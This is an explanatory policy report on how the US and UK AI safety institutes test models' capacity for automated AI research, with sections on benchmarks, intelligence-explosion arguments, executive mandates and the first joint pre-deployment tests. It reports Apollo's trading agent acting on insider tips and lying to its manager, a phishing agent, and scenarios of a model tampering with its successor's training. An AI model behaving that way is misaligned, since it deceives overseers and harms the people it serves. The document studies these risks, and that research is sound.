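# Government testing of AI systems' ability to do AI research and development

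## What the tests measure and why governments care

The United States and Britain each run an institute that tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. The best-known tests cover biology and computer attacks, where a model might help someone do serious harm. Since 2024 the institutes have also tested how well models write software and build better AI systems, which are less obviously dangerous skills. Building better AI systems is called AI research and development (AI R&D). When AI systems do this work themselves, by writing code, running experiments, training models and choosing what to try next, researchers call it automated AI R&D.

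Scores on such tests are hard to interpret because the same number can support several readings, each calling for different laws and responses. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the November 2024 report by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes on their first joint exercise, describes a test in which an agent (a model with tools and a goal, which acts in repeated steps) had to improve the quality or speed of a machine learning model. On average, it got 57% of the way from no improvement to the best human result. A trade official could read that score as a sign of economic strength. A security official could read it as a measure of how much expert help a hostile group might get in building a harmful model of its own. Someone who worries about AI systems improving AI systems faster than people can supervise them would see it as an early data point in that trend.

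### One cycle of research

Much of AI R&D is ordinary programming, so it makes some sense to test the two together. The differences between them become clear when one follows a single piece of research from start to finish. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions one of the field's easy early gains, removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web. A team that has not yet discovered this gain can serve as an example.

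A researcher first has to suspect that repeated text in the training data wastes training time, and choose to test that idea over a dozen others competing for the same machines. The team then writes a program to find near-duplicates, uses it to clean the dataset, and debugs both. For the experiment, it trains one model on the original text and another on the cleaned text, spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures. In the analysis, it compares the two models to judge whether the difference is real and whether it would persist in a far larger model. Finally, the team decides what to do next, such as scaling up, adjusting the filter, or dropping the idea and returning to the others.

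A software engineer mostly does the coding step, and usually knows what the program should do and can check fairly quickly whether it does it. A researcher does not know whether the idea is good, and finding out takes computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that researchers work with ambiguous goals and need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

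Common tests cover the middle of this cycle well but its two ends badly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four widely used benchmarks and finds that current evaluations mostly cover tasks related to software engineering. SWE-Bench has agents repair faults in open-source programs, which involves no research. MLE-Bench draws on machine learning competitions, RE-Bench sets research engineering problems that human experts have also attempted, and PaperBench asks for the replication of published papers. An agent working on these last three does run experiments, read the results and try again, but somebody else has already chosen the problem and decided how to score the results. Choosing ideas plays a small part in the usual test sets, although it can be tested. The paper cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would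 do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts.

Models have advanced quickly in the middle of the cycle. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that agents beat humans at two-hour research engineering tasks but fell behind at eight hours. By September, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) interpreted the developers' own test reports as showing that models generally beat humans on optimization problems, even when the humans had 8 to 40 hours. Complex debugging was the exception, with pass rates still low.

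### The feedback argument

Governments' concern about models that write good research code goes beyond economics, because automating AI R&D could create a feedback loop that leads to an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument in some detail.

The feedback loop starts with AI systems that can do a good part of the research. They produce better software, meaning better algorithms, better training data and more efficient ways to train and run models. With better software, the same chips can run more capable models, and more copies of them. The developer can put these models to work on research almost at once, whereas factories take years to put a better chip design into production. The models then find the next improvement sooner, and the process repeats. An "intelligence explosion" would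 occur if this loop compressed years of AI progress into months or less.

The AI workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one research benchmark, an agent used roughly 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, while the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation makes the substantial assumption that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's systems.

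Better computers have long helped engineers design better computers without causing explosive progress, so a feedback loop alone is little evidence that AI will cause it. The outcome depends on how strong the loop is, which depends on how much of the work AI takes over and how quickly good ideas run out.

### What partial automation buys

For the first of these there is a simple formula. Let f be the share of the work, measured in time, that AI systems take over, and let s be the factor by which they speed up that share. Then

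overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI automates a fraction f of a project and does that part s times as fast as people did, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − f for the part people still do, plus f/s for the automated part. The speed-up is therefore 1/(1 − f + f/s). This is Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents.

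If the agents work ten times as fast as people (s = 10) and take over half the work, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If they take over nine tenths, it is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Even infinitely fast agents would raise these figures only to 2 and 10, because people would still need the same time for their share of the work.

One half is a realistic value to consider. In Epoch AI's 2024 study *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described their working days and commented on existing tests. Some descriptions suggested that agents able to solve those tests might automate half of a researcher's hours, though one participant stressed that the effect could vary greatly from task to task. Under the formula, an agent that passed every test in use at the time might not have doubled the pace of research.

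The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that nothing else changes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to chip design, warns that real workflows are not serial. People also adapt, and when code becomes easier to produce they may run many more experiments instead of finishing the same ones earlier. The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but it helps show why a tenfold gain on a test should not be read as a tenfold gain in research. It also makes the gaps in the tests look more serious. When f is high, the overall gain depends almost entirely on the remaining human share, which probably consists largely of the choosing and judging that the usual benchmarks leave out.

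### Returns to research, and the compute objection

When AI does all of the work, f equals 1 and the formula no longer includes a human bottleneck. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

The threshold is r = 1, as a simplified calculation that ignores duplicated effort shows. Under full automation, with a fixed stock of chips, the research workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. If r = 2, one doubling of cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient and the workforce four times as large. The next doubling needs twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes it in half the time. If r = 1, the workforce only doubles, so every doubling of research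 takes equally long. If r = 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of about 1.4, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down.

Chan, Winter and colleagues write the same thing as an equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ, where A is software quality, E is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A if and only if λ is greater than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

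The best available estimates of r are above 1, but uncertain. Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half if r stayed at that level and nothing else got in the way. But for two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1. The data also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so the estimates may attribute to better software some gains that came from more chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r.

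Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and separates two kinds of returns. Efficiency returns measure how fast a given stock of chips yields more automated research labour, and capability returns measure how fast the list of human-only tasks shrinks. Both have to exceed 1 for acceleration to take hold, because AI must be able to do the remaining tasks and also supply enough labour to spread over them. The point estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and acceleration takes hold in 49% of the simulations. This result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, on which existing sources differ by a factor of ten.

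The most common objection concerns computing power, or "compute". Research requires experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models to be informative, which nobody has settled. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments can predict results at large scale, as they already do in some cases, the constraint is much looser. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), labelled a rough research note, calls this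 one of the strongest objections but finds it unconvincing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work, because two copies of the same discovery are worth no more than one.

Acceleration is therefore possible and unproven, and its likelihood depends on quantities that a capability test does not measure.

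### Misuse, loss of control and precursors

Misuse is harm that people do using an AI system. AI R&D skill is relevant to misuse because someone who cannot train models could have an agent do it, for instance to adapt a freely available model for writing attack software. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) notes that people can already strip the safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply. An agent's help would therefore presumably matter more for harder jobs, such as training a specialised model from poor data.

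Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. It does not require a malicious user. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how automated research could lead to it: as people do less of the work, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to notice faults, and a system with aims its developers did not intend could tamper with the training of its successor. Safeguards that make a model refuse malicious requests do little to prevent this, because a developer's request to improve the next model is legitimate. Public misuse begins with release, but developers use new models for research before then, so a test just before release may come after the use that could lead to loss of control.

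A precursor capability does no harm by itself, but a later harm would require it. The Trends Report uses "precursor" for "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities" and plots these skills next to simplified tasks in AI R&D and in self-replication, meaning an AI system copying itself to other computers. Competent programming is a precursor to both misuse and loss of control. An institute whose instructions mention only misuse could therefore have good reason to test programming and AI R&D, and those tests would also produce evidence about loss of control.

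### Four questions to keep apart

How much such an arrangement is worth depends on four things that are easy to run together.

Whether an institute may test a system's ability to do AI research and development depends on its testing authority, which is the order, memorandum, law or agreement that sets out what it may or must examine. An authority that refers to malicious users may or may not cover this ability, because the most serious danger it poses involves no malicious user. An institute that tests by agreement also sees only what the developer agrees to show.

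A government may be allowed to test AI R&D capabilities and still lack a good test for them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list several weaknesses of current benchmarks. Published problems can leak into training data and inflate a score, while a poor choice of tools for the agent can lower it. Benchmarks also leave out the long projects and shifting goals of real research. Strong models soon reach the top of the scale, after which their scores can no longer be used to tell them apart.

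Most of the argument is about what to infer from a test result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI reinforces that assistance, and that the process can sustain itself. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that evaluations measure parts of the self-improvement loop without showing how a gain in research skill changes the productivity of later research.

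Cunningham and colleagues suggest a possible way to link capability scores to research productivity. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from using its models, or about 9% for each of the 16 points of progress since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the return per point is rising. The calculation is rough, and it requires a productivity figure from inside a company, which no outside test score can replace.

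An institute may publish a test score or pass it privately to the developer, and a law may impose duties based on it. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider going further, with outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally and safety conditions on continued development. But even an institute with adequate authority and a decent test can report on AI R&D for years without the scores requiring any official to make a decision.

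## 2023 to October 2024: the capability enters official mandates

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the development and use of AI. Section 3(k) of the order defines the term "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that is useful for ordinary work but could also do serious harm (Federal Register, 2023).

A model met the definition if its developer had trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and if it worked in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The drafters gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

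- making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

Unlike the weapons and cyber examples, the clause on human control does not require anyone to intend harm. It would cover a model that hid its actions from its own developer, even if every user had good intentions. It is also broad enough to cover a person who uses a model to deceive a supervisor. But the drafters were evidently considering misbehavior by systems as well as by people, because their definition of AI red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) lists "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" separately from misuse.

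Skill at AI research is separate from deception. A model could be excellent at training other models without deceiving anyone, or the reverse. An official who wanted to bring AI R&D under the definition would have had to argue that the words "such as" left room for a fourth example beyond the three listed. The wording allowed that argument, but nothing in the definition suggested it.

A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against harmful requests. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security explained in a commentary (CNAS, 2023) that the drafters included easily modified models because a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove the safeguards.

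The definition mattered mainly because it triggered a reporting duty. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make developers of these models report on their training runs, how they protected their finished models, and their red-team results. The standards agency NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Self-replication is relevant to loss of control because it makes a model harder to switch off, but it is not AI R&D, since copying a model does not improve it.

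Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty depended on training compute rather than capability. It applied to companies with any model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies reported their own test results. The order also gave agencies some work on testing, but the examples in NIST's task were cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the Energy Department's evaluation tools were for nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats.

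President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in a single line of Executive Order 14148, which also revoked actions on diversity policy and offshore drilling (Federal Register, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 brought back some of the old tasks in similar form, with a threshold based on cyber capability.

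### Britain's list after Bletchley

The British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* set misuse and loss of control as the meeting's two subjects. The UK AI Safety Institute opened on the summit's second day.

The UK AI Safety Institute's founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for early evaluations: dual-use capabilities that could be misused, societal impacts, the security of systems and their safeguards, and loss of control. Under loss of control, the department included the ability to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. It also wrote that evaluations might track "the ability to leverage AI systems to create more powerful systems", because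 this could bring rapid advances in a short time.

This is a brief official statement of the feedback argument. It does not assume a malicious user or require the more powerful system to be a weapon. The department wrote only that evaluations "may also aim" to track the ability, but the institute's stated mission, to minimise surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI", would have been reason enough to do so.

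By February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute was using the label "autonomous systems" for a danger that the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had called "loss of control" in a discussion paper published before the summit. The institute now described that paper as being about autonomous systems. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The institute limited its misuse work to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. Under autonomous systems it placed the ability of AI systems to copy themselves online, to persuade or deceive people, and "to create more capable AI models than themselves". Despite the new label, the content changed little. The institute still wrote of "the potential for loss of control" over such systems, and promised detailed assessments of whether agents could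 replicate themselves or accelerate AI development.

The institute's evidence at that stage consisted of demonstrations, two of which help explain the American wording discussed below. In the first, from the research organisation METR, the tester told an agent to steal a student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an email account to send it from. In the second, from Apollo Research, an agent managed a share portfolio for a fictional company in financial trouble and knew that insider trading was illegal. When a simulated colleague passed on a tip about a merger, the agent traded on it 70% of the time, and often lied to its manager about it afterwards. The institute warned that this was a single example in a toy environment and could not be used to estimate how often real systems would behave this way.

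By early 2024, Britain had an official testing category that explicitly included self-improvement. It had been fairly easy to create because the institute's broad list of dangers committed it to some research but placed no obligations on companies. The institute was not a regulator, relied on companies' cooperation and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

### Access by agreement

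The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST after the 2023 order, obtained access to models in much the same way. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after public release, work with the companies on ways to evaluate capabilities and risks, and join its British counterpart in giving them feedback on possible safety improvements.

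NIST's announcement names no specific capability. It mentions only research "across a range of risk areas", a phrase broad enough to include AI R&D. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. They gave the institute access to unreleased models but left open what it should look for.

### The memorandum of October 24, 2024

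Biden answered that question eight weeks later, on October 24, 2024, when he issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the memorandum on AI and national security that his 2023 order had called for. A senior administration official called it a "formal charter" for the US institute, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The testing provisions are in section 3.3 of the official text (White House, 2024).

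The memorandum covers unintended harm as well as misuse. Section 3.3(a) begins with risks that include "those stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents". *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, includes a warning in section 1(c) that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". The definition of "AI safety" in section 7 includes "unintended behavior of AI models" alongside malicious use, failures and accidents. Section 7 also adopts the definitions in Executive Order 14110, so the term "dual-use foundation model" in the memorandum includes the order's clause on evading human control.

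General statements of purpose do not tell a testing team what to run, however. That depends on the specific tasks, and these are narrower.

In Section 3.3(c), Biden directed the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, to build a lasting capacity for voluntary, unclassified safety testing before deployment, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risks. The drafters did not define "system autonomy", the only named item that refers to neither a weapon nor a type of attack. The British institute had already put the creation of more capable models under almost the same label, and the US institute could reasonably have done the same.

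The fit is not perfect, because a system can have autonomy or research skill without the other. An agent that books travel without supervision is autonomous but does no AI R&D. A model that proposes good experiments to human researchers might speed up their work a great deal without doing anything on its own. "System autonomy" therefore supports testing an agent that carries out research by itself more strongly than it supports measuring how much a model speeds up a human team.

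### What "such capabilities" refers to

Section 3.3(e)(i) contains a more specific task with a deadline. Within 180 days, or by April 22, 2025, the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, looking for capabilities "that might pose a threat to national security". (The institute and its British counterpart published their first joint test report within that period, in November 2024.) The tests had to assess whether a model could:

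1. help with offensive cyber operations
2. speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
3. carry out malicious behavior autonomously
4. "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities"
5. create any further risks that the institute identified

In section 3.3, only item 4 describes AI systems that build AI systems. Its meaning depends on the word "such", which most naturally refers to the three capabilities listed earlier in the same sentence: cyber offence, weapons development and autonomous malicious behavior. On this reading, the institute had to find out whether a model could produce a second model that was dangerous in one of those ways. This would cover an agent that can train a specialised model to break into computer networks, but not one that can train a better translation system.

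The difficult case is an agent that improves general-purpose models, for instance by discovering that removing duplicated text from the training data helps. Nobody involved wants a weapon, but a more capable general model will probably also be better at writing attack code. The clause depends on what the second model can do, regardless of why it was built. Almost any successor to a frontier model is likely to have some of the listed capabilities, so even the reading confined to harmful second models covers a good deal of ordinary AI R&D. A tester could defend a general machine learning task on this basis without mentioning loss of control.

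The narrow reading leaves out the worry that research may move faster than people can supervise it, however well the second model is protected against misuse. The clause also covers only the step from a first model to a second. It does not address whether the second could build a third more quickly, or how much of the work people would still be doing, and the feedback argument depends on both.

The phrase "such capabilities" most naturally refers to the list of capabilities immediately before it. If it instead referred to the capabilities "that might pose a threat to national security" in the previous sentence, the second model's dangerous capabilities could include the ability to build further models, and the clause would describe a self-sustaining loop. That reading is strained, and the drafters seem unlikely to have referred to an intelligence explosion so indirectly.

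### The wider reading

The phrase "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" in item 3 is a better basis for a wider mandate. The drafters did not specify whose malice they meant. METR's phishing agent fits the phrase easily, because a person gave it a malicious instruction and it did most of the work alone. Apollo's trading agent is harder to classify, because it broke the law and lied without being told to do either.

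Other parts of the memorandum favour limiting the phrase to cases like the phishing agent. They apply "malicious" to people, as in "malicious actors" and "malicious or improper use of models". The term "unintended behavior" was also available for a system that goes wrong by itself, but the memorandum does not use it here. However, item 3 refers to "behavior" rather than "use", and the memorandum's definition of AI safety attributes behavior to the models. The text does not settle the matter, though it would be odd to exclude an agent that secretly sabotaged its developer's work merely because no human had asked it to.

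If the phrase does cover such an agent, items 3 and 4 together would direct the institute to test whether a model could build another model that acts maliciously on its own initiative. That is the closest the listed tasks come to describing loss of control through automated research, but it still requires malice. An honest, obedient research agent that made its developer's work five times faster would not meet the description, although it might cause the loss of oversight that worries people.

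The last item, "other risks identified by AISI", has no such requirement, and it seems to have allowed the institute to test for self-improvement if its staff had decided that was a risk. Lawyers often read a catch-all at the end of a list as limited to things similar to those listed, and everything else on this list involves a weapon, an attack or malice. But section 3.3(a) includes accidents among the risks to be managed, and an AI system that people could no longer correct would surely be a threat to national security. The drafters also left it to the institute to identify further risks.

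A court was also unlikely to settle the dispute, because under section 8 the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government. In practice, the phrase "subject to private sector cooperation" limited testing, since a developer could refuse a test it considered irrelevant even if the memorandum allowed it.

The two readings therefore differ more over what the institute had to do than over what it was allowed to do. The institute could have completed every task named in section 3.3(e)(i) without asking whether a model might accelerate AI research beyond human supervision. It had to identify that risk itself before it could ask the question.

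The provisions on what should happen after a test also focus mostly on misuse. Section 3.3(e)(ii) required guidance for developers on biological and chemical weapons, cyber operations, harassment and impersonation, and "malicious or improper use", but not on autonomy or AI R&D. Under section 3.3(e)(iv), the institute was to convey the government's findings and recommendations to a developer when a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". This wording describes harm caused by someone using the model, so a finding about self-improvement would have fitted better in the yearly report to the President under section 3.3(e)(v), which was to summarise the institute's safety assessments whatever risk they covered.

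### Code generation as a separate ground

The institute did not need any of these arguments to test programming, because Section 3.3(e)(iii) gave it 180 days to develop or recommend ways of assessing AI systems in "science, mathematics, code generation, and general reasoning". It could add other categories relevant to general-purpose capabilities "likely to have a bearing on national security and public safety".

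This provision did not require a harmful use, or even a risk. A capability that helps the United States compete with China bears on national security just as much as one that helps an attacker. The institute could have added AI R&D as a further category on the same terms, without deciding whether the second model was dangerous or whose malicious intent mattered.

Section 3.3(e)(iii) required the institute to develop or recommend benchmarks, but did not direct it to apply them to an unreleased model or to tell a developer what a high score meant. Code generation is also only the middle of the research cycle, and general reasoning is too broad to stand in for choosing experiments and judging their results. The section is a secure basis for testing software skill and a plausible one for testing AI R&D. It is a weak basis for testing whether AI development is escaping human control, because the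 drafters gave no hint of why code generation might matter to human control.

### Whether the memorandum is still in force

Biden's national security memorandum on AI is no longer in force, although it lasted much longer than the order behind it, Executive Order 14110. When Trump revoked the order, he left the memorandum in place and told the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The Institute for Law & AI had pointed out that national security policy traditionally changes less between administrations than other policy, and for a while this case followed the pattern. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, dated March 14, 2025, revoked two other national security memoranda, on the foreign policy workforce and on arms transfers, but not the one on AI. The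 host of a Just Security podcast episode that year, *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described it as still in place.

Biden's NSM-25 remained in force for a little over nineteen months, until June 5, 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it and its associated guidance. For more than sixteen of those months, NSM-25's definition of a dual-use foundation model came from an executive order that was no longer in force, which left some doubt about whether the clause on evading human control still had any effect.

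The replacement instead addresses how defense and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, contrast Biden's voluntary testing through NIST with a new approach that brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of their contracts. Trump required that the AI systems these agencies adopt be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. This requirement protects the government as a customer, but it does not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory to build the next one.

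The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses the testing institute. Its public text has no equivalent of Biden's provisions on testing commercial models for system autonomy or for the ability to build other models. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

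## November and December 2024: the first joint American and British tests

In November and December 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) published results for two models that they had tested before release. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The companies took part voluntarily, and they have not always done so since. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes Anthropic's refusal to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

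The exercises were only loosely joint, as the quotation marks in MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) suggest. Each institute ran its own tests on its own tasks. The institutes then compared methods and findings, gave the developer early results before release, and published one technical report per model.

Both reports cover biology, cyber capabilities, and "software and AI development". The Sonnet report also covers safeguards, which both institutes got around with known methods. On the American cyber test, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no other tested model solved.

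US AISI was already testing for the ability to do AI development, under its agreement with Anthropic, when President Biden signed his national security memorandum on October 24. The institutes had given Anthropic their first findings before October 22. The new category therefore cannot have come from the memorandum's instruction to look for models that could build other dangerous models.

### How the agents worked

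For the software and AI development tests, the institutes turned each model into an agent by connecting it to a program that could carry out its instructions. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe a simple loop:

1. The program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools, and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
2. The model replies, usually with some reasoning followed by a proposed action.
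3. The program turns the proposal into a command, runs it on an isolated virtual computer, and adds the output to the record.

The loop repeated until the agent submitted its work or ran out of budget. The agent had basic tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a tool for submitting a solution. In the American machine learning test, it could also use the internet, for instance to install software.

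US AISI gave Sonnet five attempts at each task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. Each use of a tool could last ten minutes, so an attempt could take ten hours, but most ended within four. Tools ran for an average of 73 minutes per attempt. Sonnet could not submit anything during the first third of its messages, a rule meant to stop it from settling for its first idea. US AISI gave o1 ten attempts at each task and ended each attempt after 100 messages or 120 minutes of tool time, whichever came first.

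These choices affect the scores. For example, a ten-minute limit favors ideas that an agent can check quickly. Before the full run, staff tried the agents on separate practice tasks, read the logs and fixed problems that were limiting the models' performance. They tuned the agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet. This made staff less likely to underestimate the new model, but it also made comparisons with OpenAI's models less fair.

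### Nine tasks on one scale

The American test used MLAgentBench, a public set of 13 machine learning tasks. They range from CIFAR-10, a standard image classification exercise, to recent research problems such as BabyLM, which involves training a language model on a small amount of text (Huang, Vora and colleagues, *MLAgentBench*, 2024). An earlier version of the paper was titled *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, but even that version narrowed the problem to machine learning engineering, in which the agent receives a dataset and a task description and has to build a model that performs well.

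US AISI narrowed it further by dropping four tasks that came with little or no starter code, because agents spent too long getting a first version to work. BabyLM was not among the nine that remained. US AISI also wrote much fuller instructions, so that agents would not waste time working out how they would be scored, and added scripts that checked the format of a submission. These changes are sensible if the aim is to measure one skill cleanly, but they also removed some of the vagueness that makes research hard.

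In eight of the nine tasks, the agent has to improve predictions, for example of house prices, the categories of film reviews, or the sea creatures in underwater photographs. In the ninth, it has to make a language model produce text faster without changing its output. Only success in this task would directly make language models cheaper to run, the kind of gain the feedback argument depends on.

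The tasks use different measures, such as accuracy, error or speed, so US AISI converted every result to a common scale:

normalized score = (result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline)

The baseline is the performance of the starter code or, if there was none, of a very simple program, such as one that always makes the same prediction. The best human result is the top score on a public leaderboard.

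Suppose the starter code classifies 50% of images correctly, the best human entry 90%, and the agent's model 73%. The agent gained 23 percentage points over the starter code and the best human entry gained 40, so the agent scores 23/40, or 57.5%. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both become negative. If the starter code has an error of 0.50, the best human entry 0.10 and the agent's model 0.27, the score is again 57.5%.

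US AISI then limited scores to the range from 0% to 100%. If an agent's model classified only 40% of the images correctly, the agent's raw score of −25% would become 0%, the same as for an agent that submitted nothing. This lower limit stops one very bad attempt from dominating the average. The upper limit would hide the first superhuman results, because an agent that beat every human would score no higher than one that matched the best human.

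A score of 57% does not mean that the agent was 57% as good as a human researcher. The top of the scale is the best entry on a leaderboard, which an ordinary engineer might never reach. For tasks without a leaderboard, US AISI used the highest possible value of the measure, which perhaps nobody could reach. The bottom can be very low, such as a constant guess, and getting halfway from there to the best entry is presumably much easier than getting the rest of the way.

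### Whether the new Sonnet was better

The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57.3% over the nine tasks, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Its predecessor, released in June 2024, averaged 46.2%, with a standard error of 5.3 points. The standard error measures how far an average might move by chance. US AISI computed it by dividing the spread of the nine task scores by the square root of nine, so it mostly reflects how much the result might have changed with other tasks.

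US AISI found no statistically significant improvement. The gap between the two averages is 11.1 points, and if the averages are independent, its standard error is √(7.3² + 5.3²), or about 9.0 points. The gap is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, while researchers usually require about two, or 18 points here, to call a difference significant.

Both models attempted the same nine tasks, so their averages are not independent, and it is fairer to compare the models task by task. The new version did better on six tasks and worse on three, with differences ranging from a gain of 38 points on CIFAR-10 to a loss of 37 on speeding up a language model. Based on these nine differences, the standard error of the gap between the averages is about 8.4 points, so the gap is still only 1.3 standard errors. With so few tasks and differences that varied so much, the test could have detected only a very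 large improvement.

US AISI and UK AISI give 48% for the best comparison model in the text of the technical report and in the public summary, but the highest comparison score in the results table is the older Sonnet's 46.2%. The 48% may come from an earlier draft, or it may belong to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that the institutes name as a comparison but that does not appear in this table. The table also gives GPT-4o's total as 22.5%, although its nine task scores average 34%. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion about the two Sonnets.

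### The British tasks

UK AISI instead built a suite of 14 "task families", each a set of variants on one kind of problem. It adapted just over half of them from METR, the research organization behind the phishing demonstration described earlier. It had estimates of how long a human expert would need for most of the tasks, ranging from five minutes to 20 hours.

The software engineering tasks include repairing misconfigured Linux servers, fixing bugs in small code libraries, and building a simple web service. In one task that is closer to misuse, the agent has to build a fake version of Anthropic's developer interface that steals users' access keys. The general reasoning tasks mostly involve finding information and interpreting data.

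Two task families test machine learning. In the first, the agent must find the bugs in a training run that is going much worse than it should, which takes an expert one to two hours. In the second, it must write an efficient program that removes duplicates from a dataset of a million pairs of sentences, which takes an expert about six hours. The second is almost exactly the coding step in the research example at the start of this report, except that the agent doesn't have to decide whether removing duplicates is worth doing.

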